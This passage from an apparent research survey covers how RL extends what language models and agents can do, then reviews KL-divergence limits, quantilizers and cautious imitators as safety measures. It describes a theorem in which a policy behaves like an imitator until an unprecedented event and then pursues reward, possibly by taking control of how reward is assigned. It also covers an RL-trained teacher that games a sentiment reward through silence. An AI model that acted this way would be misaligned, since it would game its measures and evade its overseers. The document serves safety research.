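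Allowing more searches helped both models by similar amounts. The base model solved 67 of the dependent questions with one search per attempt, 76 with two and 77 with five. The RL model solved 71, 80 and 81. Since the base model solved 67 with a single search, many of these questions did not need two. RL therefore seems to have improved how the agent used its searches, without teaching it to use longer chains of them. On the five questions that only the RL model solved, the base model found a passage with the right name but did not use it to write a good second search.

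Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting strategies that the base model already had, which Li and Liu call tail reweighting. The trained model's estimated divergence from the base model was about 4 to 15 nats per attempt. In principle, 15 nats is enough for the trained model to always take a path that the base model would take only once in about three million attempts.

### What an agent carries forward

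Databricks trained agents for much longer searches in *KARL* (2026). The agents started from GLM 4.5 Air, a released model that had already been post-trained, and could take up to 200 steps on the hardest tasks. When its history became too long, an agent wrote a summary and continued from it. The training objective penalised divergence from a reference model, but Databricks replaced the reference with the latest model after each of up to three training rounds.

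Databricks used RL to train an agent to write biomedical reports, scoring each report by the required facts it contained. The agent's average score rose from 66 to 85. After three rounds of training, a single report was as good on average as the best of eight from the original model, and the better of two beat the original model's best of 16. Databricks takes this as evidence that RL did more than sharpen existing behaviour.

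Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, since many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only with more attempts. The best score also doesn't count newly solvable problems, because it can rise when every report includes a few more facts.

Another agent practised finding a person or thing that matched several clues. Among prompts on which the original model had failed all 16 attempts, 37% became at least partly solvable after RL, even though Databricks had left those prompts out of training. Part of this could be chance, because 16 samples can easily miss something that a model does 5% of the time, as in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of strategies. The original model would probably have solved some of these prompts too if sampled again.

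To find out where the improvement came from, Databricks let one model do the searching while another wrote the summaries:

| Model that searched | Summaries by the original model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Better summaries alone raised the agent's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while better searching alone raised it by only 2. A summary determines which facts every later step can use, so changing a few summaries can redirect the rest of a long attempt. Measuring divergence only on the search queries would miss most of what improved the agent.

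Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agent training on a much larger scale. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, with attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and raised the model's score on a software benchmark from 58.4 to 72.6. The score is an average over three attempts, so it cannot show whether coverage grew. Before RL, Xiaomi trained the model on examples of agents at work to widen the range of actions that RL could explore. The stated training objective has no KL penalty. A KL limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 1,000 nats over a 100,000-token attempt.

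### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

All of these agents started from models that already had considerable training in answering requests or using tools. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects what RL adds. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with an unusually large share of mathematics, and saved versions along the way. On each version, they separately tried RL alone, imitation of worked solutions, and imitation followed by RL on the same questions.

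After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised single-attempt success on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. Applied directly to a pretrained model, RL also raised pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and RL then reduced that gain slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands what a pretrained model can do, and that the sharpening others have reported arises when RL follows supervised fine-tuning.

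The order of training partly determines which stage is credited with the gain in coverage. For versions pretrained on at least 10 billion tokens, direct RL and the two-stage method ended with similar pass@32, but in the two-stage method imitation had made most of the gain before RL began. Earlier fine-tuning can't explain all sharpening, since Yue and colleagues also found it in purely pretrained models, often at more than 32 attempts.

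Pretraining still had a strong effect on how much RL could achieve. Direct RL was less effective on competition mathematics. There, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the benefit of RL much more than making the model four times larger. RL from the earliest versions was also unreliable. Two runs from the 4-billion-token version had almost identical rewards during training, but one barely improved its single-attempt test score and got worse at pass@32. The KL penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.001), so these results provide little evidence about learning under a strict KL limit.

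### Games with and without human examples

In games, developers can train agents without human examples. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human games of Go before improving through play against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and was given only the rules. At each turn, a search explored possible continuations. The neural network then learned to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner, and these predictions improved the next search.

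After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A network that Silver and colleagues trained only to imitate human experts predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. A larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar learning method but started from human games. Master also had some hand-designed inputs, so the human games were not the only difference.

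AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed human examples much more. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players (*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). During RL, they penalised divergence from the imitation-trained model and rewarded some agents for following plans taken from human games. In their comparisons, the version without human data was by far the weakest, and using the data throughout training worked better than using it only at the start. The finished system placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

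An agent starting from scratch can discover useful play more easily in Go than in StarCraft. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, and games against an equally strong opponent provide both wins and losses at every skill level. StarCraft has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, hides much of the map, and can take thousands of steps to produce a winner. Random play almost never produces a sensible strategy in StarCraft, so staying close to human play kept AlphaStar exploring strategies it could learn from.

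A human prior makes discovery possible when unguided exploration almost never earns a reward. It limits the system when the system can generate its own informative practice and the best strategies are far from human ones. Language is closer to StarCraft in needing such a prior, since random tokens almost never form a proof or a working program. The prior could also help early in a training run and hold the model back later, which is one reason to reset the reference model as training proceeds.

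### Search with a fixed model

A system can go well beyond what its language model normally writes, even if the model gets no further training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score new versions. The system selects some earlier programs and prompts a Gemini model with them and their scores to generate an improved version. It then runs and scores the new program and stores it for later rounds.

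On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

The model's weights never change during the search, so its KL divergence from the original is zero on every prompt. The search stores its progress in the prompts instead. A model would write the ten-step solution from the earlier example in full only once in ten billion attempts, but a search that checks each step and saves the correct ones needs about a hundred attempts at single steps.

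Training would have to move the model about 23 nats from the original to make that solution reliable in one attempt. The search reaches the same result without changing the model, so a limit on the model's divergence would not restrict the search.

Later systems changed how the search works. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs that search for a solution, so a few compute-intensive model calls can direct many lighter computations. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent manage the search, whereas AlphaEvolve follows a loop designed by people. The model still matters in such systems, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger models.

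### Training on a single open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) combined search with RL on one open problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds and updates the weights after every round. This costs about $500 per problem. Many attempts start from a promising earlier solution, chosen by a rule similar to the one AlphaGo Zero used to explore moves. Because only the best solution matters, training gives extra weight to the highest rewards rather than maximising the average.

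*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a method that uses KL divergence in two ways. An optional penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting weights. A separate budget of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, controls how unevenly training weights the answers in a group. Putting equal weight on half of the answers and none on the rest would use the whole budget. This budget does not limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

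A penalty for diverging from the starting model still allows a long series of improvements, because it compares the trained and starting models on the same prompt, and that prompt can contain an earlier solution. The starting model might never write the final program from scratch but still be fairly likely to produce it when revising the previous version.

Concentrating on the best answers can discourage exploration of directions that look poor at first. *CURIO* (2026) tries to offset this with a bonus for less common token choices that lead to hard-to-predict changes inside the model.

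To separate the effects of training and search, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method on a programming task. The aim was to write the fastest possible program for a calculation on a graphics chip, where the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. The best times were:

| Training | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
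| RL on the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| RL that favours the best answers | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Two of these six versions beat the best human entry. One was the full method, and the other, which used the same training but a simpler rule for choosing which earlier solutions to reuse, won narrowly at 1,329 microseconds. The special form of RL reduced the program's running time by 78 microseconds without earlier solutions to build on, and by 858 with them. Training and search each increased the other's effect, so there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between them. Each figure comes from the fastest program a version produced, and the researchers note that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

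### Where a new mathematical result comes from

Among the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, TTT-Discover's have unusually informative comparisons. One of these results concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. As n grows, this minimum count divided by n approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on the constant, so a lower number is better.

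A second problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, also asks for the lowest upper bound. The results were:

| Method | Erdős problem | Autocorrelation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, with Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| 25,600 separate attempts, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) | 0.380932 | 1.50525 |

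On the Erdős problem, sampling the unchanged model up to 25,600 times was enough to beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve. The model could therefore already reach a previously unknown bound, which training and search then improved. On the autocorrelation problem, sampling alone did not match the human record, so the improvement came from combining training and search. On a related third problem, TTT-Discover did not beat AlphaEvolve's result.

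The model produced these constructions by writing programs that could run for up to ten minutes and that adjusted the numbers with standard optimisation methods. The results therefore came partly from ordinary computation. For the Erdős problem, the programs produced a function with 600 steps, compared with 95 in AlphaEvolve's construction and 51 in the best human one.

People chose the problems, wrote the instructions and defined the score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not intervene once the optimisation had started, and they point out that AlphaEvolve's developers had suggested some mathematical ideas to their system. On the autocorrelation problem, the model's programs built on a method from an earlier human-written paper. An important later step was to concentrate the calculation on the few constraints close to their limits.

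*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports another new result, on the largest number of ones that a table of zeros and ones can contain without including a block of ones of a given size. The block's rows and columns need not be adjacent. As in AlphaEvolve, the system makes discoveries while it searches, without training on the target problem. The result therefore did not require RL on these tables, though RL in the model's earlier training may have contributed.

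The same uncertainty applies to the Erdős bound. Even the "unchanged" model, gpt-oss-120b, was not purely pretrained, because OpenAI used RL to develop it. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the model had already seen the decisive ideas. A new theorem or record shows only that the whole system could reach it. To find out what each part contributed, researchers have to remove the parts one at a time, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did with training and search, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the model's pretraining.

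## Theory and experiments on divergence limits as a safety measure

Containment by proximity is the proposal to keep a trained model safe by keeping it close to a trusted base model. It works only if the base model almost never does the harmful thing, training keeps the divergence from that model small, and a small divergence is enough to keep harm rare. Search systems such as AlphaEvolve already weaken the second condition, since they can go far beyond their model's usual output without changing its weights. Most of the theory concerns the simpler case of a single model that changes only through training.

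### The case for a divergence limit

Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted policy (a rule for choosing actions) avoid the particular outcomes the developer fears. The policy may be mediocre or mistaken in other ways.

If the base model never produces an outcome, no model at a finite KL divergence from it does either. If the base model gives the outcome a probability of one in a trillion, a limit of 0.01 nats for the whole response keeps the new model's probability below about 1 in 1,900. That allows an enormous increase, but the outcome remains rare. The limit applies even if the developer doesn't foresee the outcome or how training might lead to it.

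Other measures, such as total variation distance, can do much worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Under a limit of 0.05, an outcome that the base model never produces could happen 5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the best-scoring policy gives extra probability only to actions that maximise expected reward, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. These are the actions that most need restraining if pursuing maximum reward is dangerous.

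Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, base a training method for control tasks on the zero-probability version of this guarantee. They assume a base policy that never enters unsafe states, such as one derived from a well-designed controller, and penalise divergence from it. When they instead fit the base policy to a record of safe behaviour, they acknowledge that it may still give unsafe states some probability. The guarantee is similarly weaker for language models, because they give almost every output some probability.

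Some experimental evidence also supports staying close. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used RL to make models with 3 to 32 billion parameters safer, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics with many settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained starting points, although larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in every model.

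This makes distance a useful warning sign, especially as nothing in the mathematics problems encouraged unsafe behaviour. But more aggressive fine-tuning may increase the distance and separately damage safety, so the result doesn't show that limiting the distance would have preserved safety. The scores are also averages, so very rare behaviour barely affects them. A divergence of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token answer, which is far too much for the mathematical guarantee to be useful.

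Sabbaghi and colleagues propose training the starting model so that its reward stays high in every model within a chosen divergence ρ. For a small ρ, the lowest average reward in that neighbourhood is approximately

average reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward).

With an average safety score of 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a divergence limit ρ of 0.02 nats, the worst-case score is about 0.93. The score can therefore fall less for a model whose answers are consistently safe than for one with the same average and a few very unsafe answers. In experiments, models trained this way kept much more of their safety during later fine-tuning. However, the limit applies to the average divergence over prompts, so a model could still become very unsafe on a few of them.

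### Closeness to an imitator

Developers usually train a base model to imitate people. Even if those people are trustworthy, the base model only approximates them, so a model that stays close to it may not be close to them.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the trusted people always choose tails, and the imitator chooses heads 1% of the time because it has seen too little evidence to rule heads out. The divergence from the people to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Now suppose the RL-trained model also chooses heads 1% of the time. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite because they never choose heads.

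Imitation training makes the divergence from the people to the imitator small. This divergence can stay small even if the imitator gives some probability to things people never do, as long as it still predicts well what they actually do. RL can then increase that probability. In the coin example, making heads certain requires a divergence from the imitator of only 4.6 nats.

### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

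Cohen and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, more training data doesn't solve the problem for situations that have never occurred before, even though one might expect the extra data to teach the imitator what people never do.

The ideal imitator considers every computer program that could describe how the people choose their actions. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), then increases the weight of programs that predicted the observed actions well. Its prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

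Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first time that the next action would probably send an email to the White House. For every program s that describes the people, there is a slightly longer program that behaves like s until E happens and then pursues the highest possible reward. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change their relative weights. If the longer program needs at most D extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−D) times the weight of s.

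The same is true of every program the imitator considers. When E happens, at least 2^(−D) of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that now pursue reward, even if the people would never do so. The number of extra bits is

D = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d,

where K(·) is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the measure of reward, v is the level of reward to reach, and ξ(history) is the probability that the imitator gave to everything observed so far. The product of the last two tells the search for a good policy when to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

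The theorem is that, for any v below the best achievable reward, there is a policy π that does better than v after E happens and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ D bits.

The last step of the proof is short. Because at least 2^(−D) of the imitator's weight follows π, every sequence of actions a satisfies ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−D) π(a). Rearranging this gives

log₂(π(a) / ξ(a)) ≤ D.

The left-hand side is at most D for every sequence, so the KL divergence, which is its average over the sequences that π produces, is also at most D. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so a D of 20 bits corresponds to a KL budget of about 14 nats.

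The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or how long π acts. More data matters only because the simplest events eventually happen, and the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a given timestep for the first time is an unprecedented event, and even a very distant timestep can have a short description, such as 10¹⁰⁰. An agent could imitate people without diverging from them until such a timestep, then use all the divergence its limit allows.

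D depends on the programming language, and nobody knows how large it would be for a real system. As a rough comparison, a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a 100,000-token attempt. That is about 1,400 bits, enough for a program of around 180 ordinary characters.

The theorem alone doesn't show that the policy is dangerous. To conclude that it is, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward is imperfect, that near-maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of how people assign the reward, and that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. They prove that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that RL would find it. Unlike Solomonoff induction, a neural network may not keep a hypothesis for every short program. Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a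 problem that arises there could also arise as real predictors become more careful.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for signs of the same problem in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mistral's pretrained model Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained only the teacher with RL, rewarding it after each student reply with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

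The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a suitable strength. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never improved. They therefore built a hard limit on the divergence into the agent and set it to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because silent turns use very few tokens, the teacher could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't stay silent as reliably, but it still used most of its budget on silence.

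Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty replies, the base model was also likely to produce another, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. In conversations twice as long with the same limit on total divergence, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers conclude that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

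They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A divergence limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed closer to the base model than to the people the model imitates, as in the coin example.

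The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody measured how often such conversations occur in Mixtral's training data. Web text contains many broken transcripts and blank lines, and Mixtral learned to imitate those as well as good teachers. In that case, RL would simply have made a rare behaviour common. The researchers acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple. They also describe both the base model and their RL as too weak to produce the failure in the theorem, and the outcome was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

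### When a higher score stops meaning better answers

The silent teacher is an example of *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps raising the measured reward after real quality has started to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimisation depends on divergence. Human judgements were too expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against those smaller models.

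The small models' scores continued to rise, but the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the large model's score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β ln d).

Best-of-n draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β makes performance decline sooner. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n performs best at a divergence of 4 nats and is no better than the original model at 16. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, though another simple curve fitted about as well.

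These results support limiting divergence insofar as the reward tracked true quality better near the base model. They don't establish a safe number of nats, because RL used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. True quality at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also note that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL limit.

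A more accurate reward model can justify a larger budget, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of human comparisons, σ measures how much the true reward varies between responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise this limit. Collecting 500 times as much data increases the logarithm by only about 6.2 nats.

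They tested this with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the best true reward grew almost exactly in line with √(ln M), though ln M fitted nearly as well. The theory assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, and in the tests they reweighted or selected stored answers instead of training a language model.

Over-optimisation curves describe average quality, so a developer who stops optimising at the peak still doesn't know how often the model does something terrible. A model could be at its most helpful on average and still cause a disaster once in a million answers.

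### Rare, extreme errors

Even a very small KL budget can fail to protect against some kinds of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Their result depends on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

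If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can raise its average reward as much as it likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as it likes. To do this, it makes an extremely high reward slightly more common. The table shows the cost with a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and with a light one, where it is e^(−t). In both rows, the average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light one:

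| Reward to exceed | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL cost with the heavy tail | KL cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same average gain with less divergence from the base model by targeting more extreme rewards. If those rewards come from measurement errors, the policy's answers may be no more valuable than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find such a policy and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. The 0/1 rewards common in RLVR are bounded, so they can't cause this problem.

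The same arithmetic applies to harm. If the base model's harm is heavy-tailed, with most of the expected harm coming from very rare disasters, a tiny divergence can increase the expected harm enormously. A KL limit restricts how often disasters happen, but this may be poor protection if their size has no practical limit.

Kwa and colleagues reach a much more favourable result for light-tailed errors. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and the result can fail without it. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only ordinary answers have errors, and those errors vary more than the true value does. Selecting for extremely high scores then finds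 ordinary answers with large positive errors, and the average true value falls back to that of the base model.

Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models and found mostly light tails. A search for unusual high-scoring text found nothing that would exploit the KL penalty. Using the best result 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. But if reward models generally have light tails, over-optimisation like that in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors and true value are probably not independent.

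Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more strongly. One version, of order 2, is

ln Σ P(x)² / Q(x),

where P is the trained model and Q is the reference. In the heavy-tailed example, the two policies have Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme policy now costs more.

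A limit on Rényi divergence provably keeps the average reward within a finite bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, although tails like 1/t³ are too heavy for that class. The bound applies to the measured reward, so it prevents runaway scores but does not guarantee good answers.

### Quantilizers

At the highest order, Rényi divergence depends only on the largest factor by which training raises any probability. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* directly limits this factor. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the quantilizer proposal, illustrates the need for such a limit with an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

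A quantilizer ranks the plans that the base model might produce by their score, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the base model's probabilities. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, which is 100 times for q = 1%. The expected amount of any harm also rises by at most this factor, even if the developer never thought to measure it.

Suppose that one plan in a million is catastrophic and that these plans get the highest scores. An optimiser that always chooses the best plan would choose a catastrophic one. A quantilizer does much better, including against an optimiser with a KL budget equal to the quantilizer's own divergence, ln(1/q):

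| Top share q | Divergence | Chance of catastrophe with a quantilizer | Highest chance with the same KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

An optimiser limited by KL divergence can use all of its allowed divergence to make catastrophic plans more likely, whereas a quantilizer has to spread its choices over the entire top-ranked share of plans. The quantilizer also helps when harm is heavy-tailed, because it limits the increase in expected harm as well as how often harm occurs.

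The guarantee is useful only if the base model's expected harm is still small after being multiplied by 1/q. If 1% of the base model's plans are harmful and they score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% always chooses a harmful one. The limit must also apply to whole plans rather than to each step separately. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps could make some sequences about a million times as likely as they are under the base model.

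Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since drawing n answers and keeping one makes any answer at most n times as likely. A developer who trains a new model to imitate the selected answers loses this guarantee, because the new model may give answers that neither the base model nor best-of-n sampling would produce.

A quantilizer would also reduce the danger in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. If the imitator gave reward-seeking behaviour a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would raise it to at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a KL budget of 20 bits would allow that behaviour every time. But the quantilizer restricts discoveries just as much, so a brilliant plan that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts could appear at most once in ten million.

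### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator itself. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so it gives an action some probability if any of them does. Their alternative, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, keeps the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

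Suppose that two equally plausible hypotheses remain:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Ordinary average | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The ordinary imitator gives action C a probability of 5%, which RL could amplify. The cautious imitator rules C out because, under one plausible hypothesis, the people would never do it. Its action probabilities add up to 90%, and it asks a person what to do the remaining 10% of the time. Vassoyan and colleagues took the opposite approach for arithmetic, using a penalty that became weaker where the base model was uncertain.

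As long as the true description of the people is among the hypotheses kept, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people, and it never takes an action that the people would never take, however large the budget b is.

The parameter α controls how many hypotheses the imitator keeps. The true description stays among them with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times that description's starting weight. This could require keeping a very large number of hypotheses, any one of which could prevent an action. If describing the people took 1,000 bits, α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰³ for a 99% guarantee.

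Requests for help become rarer over time. The earlier work proves that the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. But the probability could still fall as slowly as t^(−0.4), which is 0.4% at the millionth step, and the total number of requests would then grow without limit.

The remedy makes the base model more trustworthy but doesn't change what a KL budget allows. If the people the base model imitates do something once in 22,000 cases, RL can still make the model do it every time within a budget of 10 nats. The budget completely rules out only what those people would never do.

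No one knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could miss an important hypothesis. They also concede that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit a superhuman system. They aim for "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe, rather than the best possible performance.

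### Whether distance can separate good novelty from bad

KL divergence depends only on probabilities and has no term for harm, so it treats a cure and an equally improbable poison the same way. The same is true of Rényi divergence, total variation and the quantilizer's limit.

A developer could instead use a distance that accounts for what the outputs mean. Comparing their wording wouldn't be enough, since instructions for a medicine and a poison may differ by a single number. Kwa and colleagues discuss a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to compare the situations that two agents bring about, rather than their actions. This is closer to what matters, but KL divergence between situations has the same weakness with heavy tails. To put the poison further away than the medicine, someone has to judge which consequences are worse.

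The reward could supply this judgement, while the limit reduces the damage if the reward is wrong. This arrangement makes sense when useful behaviour is already fairly common in the base model, because a tight limit then reduces performance only slightly. It works less well for real discoveries, because the developer has to loosen the limit to reach them and rely more on the reward in unfamiliar cases, where its errors are hardest to find.

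The more reliably people can judge an output's consequences before acting on it, the less they need to rely on its closeness to a base model. A computer can check a formal proof, so people can safely accept one without trusting the model that wrote it, even if the proof is very unlike anything the base model would write. No comparable check exists for a new drug or an economic policy, whose harm may appear only after it is in use.

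## Judging a trained model by its base model in practice

Testing a finished system for every danger is slow and never complete, so developers and regulators also look for simpler signs of what it can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed relying partly on how well the purely pretrained model predicts text, which can be measured before RL begins.

### What perplexity measures

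Suppose a model reads a short text and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39 nats. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity, the cross-entropy or, when they measure it on a pretrained model, the pretraining loss. *Perplexity* is e raised to this average, or 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity.

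For text drawn from a distribution P and a model with distribution Q, the expected loss is

H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

No model can remove H(P), the unpredictability of the text itself. A limit on perplexity therefore restricts how closely a pretrained model may match real text, while a KL budget restricts how far later training may move the model from its reference. Cohen and colleagues also showed, with their coin example, that a low loss doesn't make a base model trustworthy.

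### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, pretraining loss should track the most important part of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the post's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

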